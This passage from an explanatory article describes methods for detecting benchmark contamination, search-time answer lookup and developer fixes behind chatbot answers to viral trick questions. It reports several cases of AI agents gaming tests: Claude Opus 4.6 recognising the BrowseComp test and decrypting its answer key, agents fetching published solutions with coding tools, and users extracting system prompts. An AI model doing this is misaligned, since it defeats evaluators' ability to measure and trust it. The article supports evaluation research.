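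However, the two groups of articles also differed in date. Duan and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of models with public training data, on seen and unseen Wikipedia articles from the same period. On the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the AUC of Min-K% was 0.517. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.719. Recent articles contain new names and terms, to which an older model assigns low probability, so the test was mostly detecting the date.

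This mistake was widespread. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership tests, found strong differences between the seen and unseen texts in all six datasets it examined. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) separated the two groups with simple classifiers that did not use the model. Researchers are still developing membership tests, and *Gap-K%* (2026) treats Min-K% and its successor Min-K%++, which normalises the log-probabilities first, as the methods to beat. But a high AUC means little unless the seen and unseen texts match in topic and date.

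Min-K% can detect questions that were recently added to a model's training data. Shi and colleagues inserted 200 questions from each of several benchmarks into a small amount of extra training text and held out another 200 from each for comparison. Min-K% distinguished the two groups with an average AUC of 0.86. The result depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's parameters. When they cut it to a tenth, the AUC on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

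Membership tests give false alarms on predictable text, such as a question made of stock phrases. They also miss slightly edited copies. When Duan and colleagues set the simplest test, which uses the average over all tokens, to flag 10% of unseen texts, it flagged none of the training texts in which they had swapped a single token for a random one. Later training can make detection even harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined models that were deliberately trained on test questions and then given reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers to practice problems. Three detectors had average AUCs between 0.47 and 0.57. A detector that compared the model with a second one reached 0.88, but a suitable second model is hard to find because most models train on much of the same web.

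### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that avoids comparing different texts. The order of the questions in most benchmarks is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect a model that never saw a benchmark to assign a higher probability to the published order than to any other. A model that trained on the published file may have learned the order and therefore assign it a higher probability.

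The tester joins all the questions into one long text and calculates its log-probability, then shuffles the questions and repeats the calculation m times. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

Suppose 3 of 99 shuffled versions are more probable. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04, so a model that had never seen the benchmark would give a result this extreme only 4% of the time. If no shuffled version is more probable, p = 0.01, the lowest value 99 shuffles can give.

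Getting a much lower p-value this way would take an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into r blocks of neighbouring questions. For each block they calculated

s = log p(published order) − average log p(shuffled orders),

and tested whether the average of s was above zero. Suppose that five blocks give 2.0, 1.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 1.5. The average is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 0.96, so t = 1.6/(0.96/√5) = 3.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Oren and colleagues used 50 blocks, which can produce far smaller values.

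To check the method, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten benchmarks. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. It missed all three that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. In a further experiment, the test began to detect benchmarks at around four copies.

They then tested four public models and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions. Since they reported 31 results for these models, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 3% of the time.

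The order test gives false alarms when the order isn't arbitrary, for example if the questions are numbered or near-duplicates are next to each other. Oren and colleagues had to leave out 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, because the test flagged them even on models that could not have seen them. The test also misses paraphrases, shuffled copies and most copies that appear only once in the training data. It can't be used on a question that circulates on its own, because one question has no order.

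### Why these tests need many questions

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the smallest leak that a test can find. It uses a measure of how well the test separates seen from unseen questions:

e = (average score of seen questions − average score of unseen questions) / standard deviation of unseen scores.

If the tester checks m questions and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, the smallest share of leaked questions that the test will detect 80% of the time is roughly

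α = 2.49/(e√m).

The table gives this share for a fairly good test (e = 0.5) and for a test with e = 0.06. The second value corresponds to the AUC of 0.517 that Duan and colleagues measured, if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Questions tested | Smallest detectable leak, e = 0.5 | Smallest detectable leak, e = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 100 | 50% of the questions | None |
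| 1,000 | 16% | None |
| 10,000 | 5% | 41% |

"None" means the test would often miss the leak even if the model had trained on every question. With e = 0.06, the tester would need about 1,700 questions to detect a complete leak. With only one question, e would have to be about 2.5, far higher than Min-K% achieves on matched texts.

The formula is only a guide, especially for small sets. Shihab and colleagues tested its recommended number of questions in nine cases, and that number failed in all nine. But the formula's main lesson holds: "no evidence of contamination" may only mean that the test was too weak to find any. Anyone who reports this result should also report the smallest leak the test could have found.

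Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked three newer methods on 25 models and found that only 201 of 335 outcomes were correct. One method, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak membership scores and compares a suspect set with a set the model has certainly not seen. It wrongly indicated that all three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on the practice questions of two benchmarks, probably because the practice and test questions differed in style or difficulty. It also missed real training on a set of medical exam questions in every model tested.

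Another method, CoDeC, measures whether seeing one question from a benchmark helps a model predict the others. If the model has already trained on the benchmark, the extra question should help little. CoDeC could tell broad sources of training data apart, but it gave nearly the same score to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues concluded that a developer's open record of its training data is still the most reliable evidence.

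### Asking for the rest of the text

A tester who sees only the chatbot's replies can give it the first part of a question and ask for the rest. Web search must be off, or the chatbot could look the text up. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) used two prompts. One named the benchmark and asked for the second part exactly as it appeared there, and the other asked for a plausible ending without naming the benchmark. A model that is only good at guessing should do about equally well with both, so if it does clearly better with the first prompt, it probably remembers the benchmark.

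*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. When given only the first 60% of each question, the model accurately reconstructed the rest for more than half of them. When given 80%, it answered 63.8% of the questions correctly, even though the missing part often specifies what to solve for.

In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* used a stricter version of this test on four base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into chatbots. The researchers showed each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with its reference answer, and no part of it had been in the input.

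| Share of the benchmark written out | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 4.4% | 80.1% |

ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out HumanEval problems in their published order and reproduced a spelling mistake, "examble", which can't be a coincidence.

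A tester can also look for details that appear only in hidden grading rules. When asked to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. Harmony textbooks give standard ranges for choir voices, so this example alone proves little. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the model was asked to list its instructions for 66 tasks, it stated apparent hidden rules on 34. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on only 6, and that difference is harder to explain by good guessing.

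Completion tests give false alarms when the rest of a text is easy to guess. For example, WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model given one sentence can often produce the other. As a result, 13–14% of it appeared to have leaked into the training data of each of the four base models. The tests also miss leaks when a model has learned the answer but can't recite the question, or when fine-tuning stops it from reciting text.

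People who build a benchmark can avoid the guessing problem by putting a marker string in its files, which is a long random code that appears nowhere else. Model developers can search for the code and leave the marked files out of training, and testers can ask a model to complete it. If the code has 32 random digits in base 16 and the tester supplies the first half, the chance of guessing the second half is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. *SoK* also recommends unique random sequences for testing membership methods.

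If a model completes the marker, it trained on some page that contained the code, but that page may have been an article about marker strings with no test questions in it. The method also misses copies of the questions from which somebody removed the code. People who repost a riddle almost never include the marker, so a developer who filters out every page with the marker may still keep hundreds of unmarked copies.

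### Comparing published questions with new ones

The tester can measure whether a model does better on the published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, instead of looking for traces of the text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from human writers who used no language models, and kept the problems secret at first.

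The researchers tried to make GSM1k as difficult as GSM8K. They asked writers for problems with a set number of steps, in the same proportions as in GSM8K. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the researchers dropped any problem where the two answers differed. They dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers also matched those in GSM8K. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, others solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier.

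Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could do arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Leakage was probably only part of the explanation. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its developers' method of rewarding correct steps may have passed on information about the solutions. A developer can also train on problems written to resemble a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that scores best on it. A drop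 on new questions shows that the published score is too high, but doesn't identify the cause.

Larger gaps have appeared recently in programming. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compared scores on 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with scores on versions that had slightly different requirements or starting code.

| Tasks solved | Original | Altered | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
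| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 |

The researchers take this as a sign that the models are overfitted to familiar tasks. That is plausible, but the altered tasks may also be harder. To separate the two effects, they would need to test both versions on people, as Zhang and colleagues did, or on a model that had certainly never trained for DeepSWE.

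A comparison that takes less work uses existing questions from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its main training data ends. Annual exams and programming contests are good sources. A sharp fall in accuracy after the cutoff suggests that the older questions had leaked into the training data. But newer questions may also be harder or cover newer topics, a problem like the one that newer Wikipedia articles caused for the membership tests. To check for this, the tester can give both groups of questions to a model whose cutoff is earlier than both. If that model's accuracy falls just as much, the fall comes from differences between the questions.

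### Leaks that hardly raise the score

A model can train on a question and gain almost nothing from it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) added benchmark questions and their answers to the training data of small models, and kept similar questions out for comparison. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, correctly answered 49% of the unseen questions, 65% of those it had seen four times, and 96% of those it had seen 144 times.

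Current models train on far more text per parameter, and the benefit of having seen a question shrinks as training goes on. When Bordt and colleagues trained a smaller model on 15 times the usual amount of text, 12 copies of a question spread through the data made no measurable difference. A model could forget even 144 copies if it then trained on enough new text. In a larger test, showing OLMo-7B several benchmarks four times raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of its remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about 2 points. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that more copies had a larger effect and that models forgot them with further training.

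Examples repeated throughout training had the most lasting effects. Famous riddles are therefore a concern, because they appear on many web pages. Leaks during fine-tuning are also a greater concern, because little or no training follows to reduce their effect.

ERNIE's scores on GSM8K show that proof of a leak can reveal little about a model's ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counted the model's answer as wrong on every question it had written out, which lowered its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The model had answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly, which made up only 19.9% of the test, compared with 92% of the ones it had written out. It may have trained on the remaining questions too without being able to recite them. But the drop in its score comes almost entirely from the scoring rule, so 17% doesn't measure the model's real level in arithmetic.

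### What works for a single viral question

Most of these methods don't work for one short question. With the car wash question, Min-K% would rely on about three tokens, and there is no order to test and no marker to complete. The tester can instead run a completion test by giving the chatbot the question up to "The car wash is 50" and seeing whether it continues with the exact words of the original. They should do the same with several new questions of their own, because an ordinary guess could come close. If the chatbot repeatedly completes only the viral question word for word, it has probably seen that question before.

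The best evidence often comes from comparing the date the question was first published with the model's dates. The tester needs a fixed snapshot of the model, its release date, and the training cutoff stated by the developer.

| Question first published | What follows |
|---|---|
| After the snapshot's release | This question was not in published text that the snapshot trained on |
| Between the cutoff and the release | It was probably not in the main training data, but may have been in later fine-tuning data |
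| Before the cutoff | It may have leaked, and a widely shared question probably did |

The car wash question appeared in February 2026, so no snapshot released before then could have learned it from the web. Training data from later that year may contain it many times, often with the answer, because articles about the chatbots' mistake also explained why you have to drive. The surgeon riddle is so old that it is probably in every current model's training data. For a question that old, the tester can assume a leak and go straight to newly written variants.

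If an older snapshot of the chatbot fails the question and a newer one passes, the newer one may have learned the answer from its training data, or it may just be a better model. As with Smith's retest, the tester needs new questions of the same kind to tell which.

Dates can mislead in two ways. An older question may have the same solution in different words, as many of the duplicates in Olmo 3's training data did, so the tester should search for earlier variants as well as exact copies. Developers can also see a question before the public does. Zhang and colleagues had to send their secret arithmetic problems to the companies whose models they were testing, and held a few back in case the rest leaked. Smith's questions also reached OpenAI's computers as soon as he typed them in, before he had published anything about them.

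## Check whether the system looked the answer up

A model can't have trained on a question first published after the model's release, but a chatbot with web search can still find it online. If the question has gone viral, the search will probably return the correct answer and articles about why chatbots get it wrong.

### How a system looks something up

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divide web search into two operations, searching and visiting. A system that can do both typically works like this:

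1. The model reads the question and decides whether to search.
2. It writes a query, which may differ from the user's wording.
3. A search engine returns a ranked list of addresses, each with a short extract from the page.
4. The model picks some of the pages, and the system opens them and adds their text, or a summary of it, to the model's input.
5. The model either searches again or writes its reply.

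Looking up an answer doesn't change the model's parameters, so the same model with search off is no better at the question afterwards. Some products search more widely than the user might expect. Google says that AI Mode, the chatbot in its search engine, splits a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once.

A search can bring back both a trick question and an explanation of why models get it wrong. In a discussion that felix089 started on the forum Hacker News, a commenter described telling Google Search about a car wash question that most AI agents reportedly get wrong, and asking whether Google did better. The commenter hadn't said what the question was, but Google's reply included its name, the "Car Wash Test", an almost word-for-word quotation, and an explanation that many models focus on the short distance. The test had gone viral only recently, so this information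 probably came from the web and not from training. If the same system then recommended driving to the car wash, that would be very weak evidence that it had worked the answer out.

In *The Car Wash Test*, a blogger who tried the question on several chatbots credits Gemini 3 Fast's success partly to live web access, because its reply suggested that it had looked the question up. That is plausible, but confirming it requires a record of the search.

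Before testing a chatbot, a tester can search for the question to see what the chatbot would find. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this for 513 questions from the MMLU benchmark. It used the first 150 characters of each question as the query and checked the extracts from the top five results. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions. Some of these matches must be accidental, since a short answer can appear on an unrelated page. For 13.8% of the questions, the extracts contained both the answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

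### Turn search off and compare

The tester should ask the question at least ten times with search on and ten times with it off. The car wash question requires no facts from the web, so if the chatbot does much better with search on, it has probably found something about the question itself. For a question about last week's news, the same improvement only shows that search is working.

A system may have looked the answers up even if turning search off barely changes its score. Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research 100 medical exam questions. It got 99% right with search on and 97% with search off. With search on, it opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the questions. It probably knew most of those answers already, but someone who compared only the two scores would not have suspected that it had seen them.

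A system can also search for an answer it already remembers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes LiveBrowseComp, a test that uses only facts from the previous 90 days. Every model got less than 2% right without search, and with search they scored about 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, an older test of web research. People solved about as many tasks on both tests in about the same time, so the new questions don't seem to be harder. The models apparently used search on the older test partly to confirm what they remembered.

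Turning off the search tool may not be enough if the system has other tools. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that some AI agents had used their programming tools to fetch published solutions from the internet. On a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and OpenAI's o3 once. Agents also found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file, which they could read without internet access. If a system can run programs, the tester therefore has to cut off its network access and check the files it can read.

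Even with search off, a chatbot with memory can reuse an answer from an earlier chat. *The Car Wash Test* used new chats, but the blogger later discussed the results and a news article about them with the chatbots. If memory was on, a retest from the same account could draw on those conversations, and the search log wouldn't show it. Using a new account with memory off avoids this.

Some systems, such as AI Mode, have no switch to turn off search because search is what the product is for. The tester can tell the chatbot not to search, but it may not comply. Testing the model through the developer interface wouldn't show what the product does, so the tester has to rely on the other checks.

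### Read the search log and the pages

A search log lists the queries the system sent and the pages it opened. Wang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak that a log can reveal:

| Kind of leak | What the system came across |
|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | An address that points to the test or to a site that hosts such questions |
| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer |
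| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and the answer |

In one test, Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba whose full log is visible, answered six sets of medical and scientific questions. On MedMCQA, the worst affected set, it came across explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 87% of all the questions and 72% with search off.

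The log also shows how the agent's answer changed. On the same set, its tentative answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it came across an explicit answer and 79% of the time one step later. Wang and colleagues counted steps with no tentative answer as wrong, so part of this rise may come from the agent giving an answer for the first time.

A suspicious web address alone is much weaker evidence. When the search results included one, the agent's accuracy was higher on four of the six sets and lower on the other two. The tester therefore has to read the pages themselves.

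Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. The agent came across explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most 2 percentage points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions that triggered leaks were easier.

Logs can be incomplete. Many commercial products show only the sources they cite, and the system may get the answer from an extract in the search results without opening the page. Pages also change, so the tester should save copies on the day of the test.

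A list of sources also doesn't show that the system copied its answer. Wunderlich reports that Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro cited US Environmental Protection Agency studies for their argument about pollution and the car wash. They had searched the web and got the right answer, but they seem to have come up with the bad argument themselves.

### Block the pages that contain answers

A tester who can block particular websites can check whether pages from those sites affected the answer. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at the company Scale AI did this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They used the term "search-time contamination" for when a system finds material from the test itself while answering. They tested three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam and two other benchmarks, and looked for copies of the questions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

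| Benchmark | Share of questions for which an agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.9–4.2% |

Han and colleagues summarise this as about 3% of questions, although the share for SimpleQA was about 1%. In one case, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the one in the dataset and chose the dataset's.

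Agents might do better on such questions because the questions are easier. To check this, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the affected questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, so the copies had helped. Because so few questions were affected, blocking the site lowers the score on the full Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a percentage point, but that can still matter when leading models have similar scores.

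The study probably missed other leaks. Its detector only checked whether a web address contained "huggingface" and the benchmark's name, so it couldn't find copies on other sites. Han and colleagues also tried limiting the search to pages published before each benchmark came out. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell, which suggests later pages had helped. But Perplexity's date filter depends on information that some pages lack, so it may let newer pages through or leave out older ones.

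Blocking a whole site can also remove useful pages unrelated to the test. The tester can block only the copies they know about. People re-uploaded Humanity's Last Exam without its access restrictions, and some removed the marker string meant to identify it.

Anthropic combined blocking with a review of the logs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). A second model read every log for signs that Claude had found the answers online. People then checked the cases it flagged, and Anthropic marked the confirmed ones as wrong. An improved version of this review later found three cases that the first version had missed, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

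### Claude and the BrowseComp answers

The agents in the Scale AI study mostly seem to have come across answers while looking for something else. Claude Opus 4.6 sought out the answer key to BrowseComp, a test with 1,266 questions that require searching the web. According to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, Claude worked out that it was being tested, identified the test and obtained the protected answers.

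In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude's scores. An improved review had flagged 11 unintended solutions in the version of the test where several copies of Claude worked together. That figure covers unintended solutions in general, not just cases where Claude recognised the test. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, Claude still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

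Rerunning the questions is a reasonable way to find out whether Claude could solve them without the leaks, but it gives Claude a second attempt at those questions only. A fairer comparison would also rerun a random sample of the other questions to see how much scores change between attempts.

The effect on the score was small, but the case shows that a blocklist of known copies may not be enough if a system can recognise a test and search for its answers. A famous trick question is especially easy to recognise, and the car wash question can be searched for by name.

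### Ask something no page discusses

The tester can avoid the problem of unknown copies by writing a new variant and first searching to make sure no page discusses it. A system that copies its answer from an article about the original will get a variant wrong if the variant reverses the answer, such as the one in which the car is already at the car wash.

The results are easier to interpret if the tester combines the variants with the comparison of search on and off:

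| Original, search off | Original, search on | New variants, search on | Likeliest source of the answer to the original, with search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fail | An answer found on the web |
| Fails | Passes | Pass | An explanation found on the web, or longer reasoning when search is on |
| Passes | Passes | Fail | Leaked training data, a targeted fix or an answer found on the web |
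| Passes | Passes | Pass | General ability, although the system may also have looked the answer up |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. An article about the car wash question explains that the car has to be there, and a system can apply that explanation to a van that needs an oil change. The system would then pass a variant that no page discusses, but still with help from the web. Running the variants with search off as well shows whether the system needs that help.

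Copied wording is further evidence. To detect whether a page contains a question, Wang and colleagues find the longest run of text that the two share and divide its length by the question's length. The same measure also applies to a reply. The original car wash question has 18 words, and Google's reply to the Hacker News commenter repeated the last 12 in a row, or 67%. The commenter's message contained only "car wash" from that run, so the system must have got the rest from a stored or retrieved text.

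This check misses paraphrases, and a one-word answer such as "drive" is too short to check this way. It can also give a false alarm, because almost anyone explaining the answer would write that the car has to be at the car wash. A model may also have learned the wording in training, so the tester should repeat the question with search off to see whether the same wording appears.

With multiple-choice questions, the tester can change the order of the options. If the system then gives the letter that a website lists as correct instead of the letter that is now correct, it almost certainly copied the answer. Wang and colleagues noticed that their agent was sometimes misled at first when a website listed the options in a different order.

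### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff presented answers that GPT-5 had looked up as if it had worked them out. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists as open or solved on his website. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 "just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and had made progress on 11 others, as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

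Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found publications that already solved the problems. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake, according to The Decoder. "Found solutions" could mean finding a proof in a publication or working one out, but "previously unsolved" was wrong.

GPT-5 did something useful by finding solutions that experts had missed, but it found them by searching the literature rather than by proving anything. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, the mathematicians who used GPT-5 to look for the solutions, explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) why the search was difficult. Bloom's site then listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, and solutions to such problems are often scattered across the literature. "Open" meant roughly that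 at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. Olson's claim in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) that GPT-5 "had simply scraped answers off the internet" therefore understates how hard the search was.

AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open, and testers have tried to rule out this kind of mistake. For the benchmark in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 problems with no known solution. The models get an offline collection of mathematics papers instead of internet access, but one of those papers could still contain a forgotten solution. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) cautions that a paper credited with solving an open problem may later turn out to overlap with earlier work.

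### Does a looked-up answer count?

The case for counting a looked-up answer is that people use whole systems, and many of those include search. People don't usually think less of a doctor for looking up a dose. Finding the right page, recognising that it answers the question and ignoring worse pages all take ability, as the Erdős searches show.

The argument against counting a looked-up answer as the chatbot's own is that testers usually ask a trick question to learn how a chatbot will handle problems nobody has written about. An answer copied from an article about the question doesn't show this. CAISI applies a similar standard to agents, objecting when they use information that goes beyond what the tester intended and wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. Someone with an unusual problem of their own won't find an article that answers it.

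If the system looked the answer up, a tester can count the answer as evidence about the system as a whole, as long as they report that search was on, but not as evidence that the model worked the answer out.

Many real answers are partly looked up and partly worked out. To test these, the tester can block only the pages that discuss the question, as Anthropic did when it reran the 11 BrowseComp questions. If the tester has found every page that gives the answer away and the system still answers correctly, that is good evidence that the system can combine ordinary sources with its own reasoning.

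## Look for human fixes and for people answering live

Turning search off doesn't rule out help from people. A developer may have repaired the system after an earlier failure, or someone may be answering while the user waits. Repairs are far more common, so a tester should look for them first.

### How InstructGPT's labelers changed answers they never saw

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work of the contractors whom Smith suspected of correcting answers overnight. OpenAI hired about 40 of them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and used their work in three steps.

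1. Labelers wrote good replies to prompts, some of them their own and some from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these replies.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's replies from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies labelers would prefer.
3. The fine-tuned model practised on about 31,000 more prompts from customers. The reward model scored each reply, and reinforcement learning adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring replies more probable. No person wrote or ranked anything in this step.

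The reward model gives each reply a number r. It predicts that a labeler will prefer reply A to reply B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73%, and with three points more it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings as well as possible. In the third step, OpenAI also reduced the reward when the model strayed too far from the first step's version. Without this penalty, a model can find odd replies that the reward model overrates.

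Labelers can influence answers to questions they never saw because the reward model can score any reply to any question. OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had left out of training. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. That evidence is weaker because it consists of selected examples.

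The labelers' influence could also make answers worse. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as when it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. They suspect this came partly from their instructions to labelers to reward replies that admitted uncertainty. Smith saw the same habit on 18 March, when GPT-3 replied that there was no definitive answer to whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat. A general habit of hedging would also explain why GPT-3 did better that day on a question about the correlation between Trump's tweets and the temperature in Pyongyang, where "no known reason" happens to be right. If so, people influenced both answers even though they wrote neither of them.

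Smith's questions could still have ended up in later training data. OpenAI took most of its prompts from the Playground, where customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. It accepted at most 200 prompts from each user and removed prompts that began the same way. The paper came out before Smith's March tests, so its data can't include those questions. But OpenAI could keep repeating the ranking and practice steps with newer prompts.

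### Three kinds of narrow fix

A developer who wants to repair one embarrassing answer has cheaper options than a new round of rankings.

| Fix | Where it is | Effect in the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples aimed at one failure | In the model's parameters | Present in snapshots made after the fix |
| Coded rule with a set reply | In the software around the model | Usually absent, if the rule belongs to the app |
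| Instruction in the system prompt | In the text before the user's message | Absent unless the tester adds it |

A tester can therefore look for the last two by asking the same question in the app and through the developer interface with an empty system prompt. If only the app gets it right, something outside the model is helping, unless the app and the interface are running different models. The tester has to match the versions as closely as the operator allows.

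Some operators publish their instructions. In 2025, Anthropic's *System prompts* included two instructions for Claude Sonnet 3.7 that were clearly about trick questions. One was to count letters by assigning a number to each before answering. The other was to start on a classic puzzle by quoting every condition word for word, to confirm that Claude wasn't "dealing with a new variant". Both gave the model a method, much like the STAR template that Jo tested on the car wash question, and neither contained an answer, so they could help with words and puzzles that nobody at Anthropic had thought of.

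The first prompts for Claude 4 left both instructions out. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) wondered whether the new models no longer needed them, and tried both kinds of question on Claude Sonnet 4. The model counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly both in the app and through the developer interface, where Anthropic's system prompt doesn't apply. So the system prompt wasn't responsible for that answer. Anthropic may have trained the new model to count letters, or the model may have picked up the answer from the web.

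Willison tried a version of the surgeon riddle that states that the surgeon is male and is the boy's father. Both in the app and outside it, Claude answered that the boy must have two fathers. When he put the old instruction about classic puzzles back into the system prompt, Claude still needed a lot of prodding to get the answer right. Willison made only a few attempts, but they give a reason not to assume that an instruction works just because an operator wrote it.

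Published prompts are also incomplete. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that the version it publishes for current models is used in some chats with web search off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Willison had already complained that the published text left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. If a published prompt contains a fix, that settles the question for the chats that use it, but if it doesn't, another version may still contain one.

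Users sometimes get a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, but an extracted prompt is weaker evidence than a published one because a model can invent text. In August 2025, users circulated what they said was GPT-5's system prompt. One copy included an instruction to assume that the wording of any riddle or trick question differed subtly from versions the model had heard before. When Çıtak (2025) reported the claim in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak*, OpenAI had not confirmed that the text was real.

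OpenAI did explain an odder instruction in 2026. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the system prompt of OpenAI's coding app Codex told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were relevant. *ChatGPT goblin bug* (Shubham, 2026) reports that the habit started with training. OpenAI had rewarded playful replies for one "nerdy" personality setting, and talk of goblins unintentionally spread far beyond it, to conversations that had nothing to do with fantasy. OpenAI removed the reward and added the instruction, which dealt with a list of named animals.

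### Did anyone fix "strawberry"?

"How many Rs are in strawberry?" became famous in 2024 because leading chatbots kept answering two. Counting letters is hard for a model because it receives words as tokens, such as "straw" and "berry", rather than separate letters. When chatbots began to get the question right, many people suspected that developers had patched that particular question.

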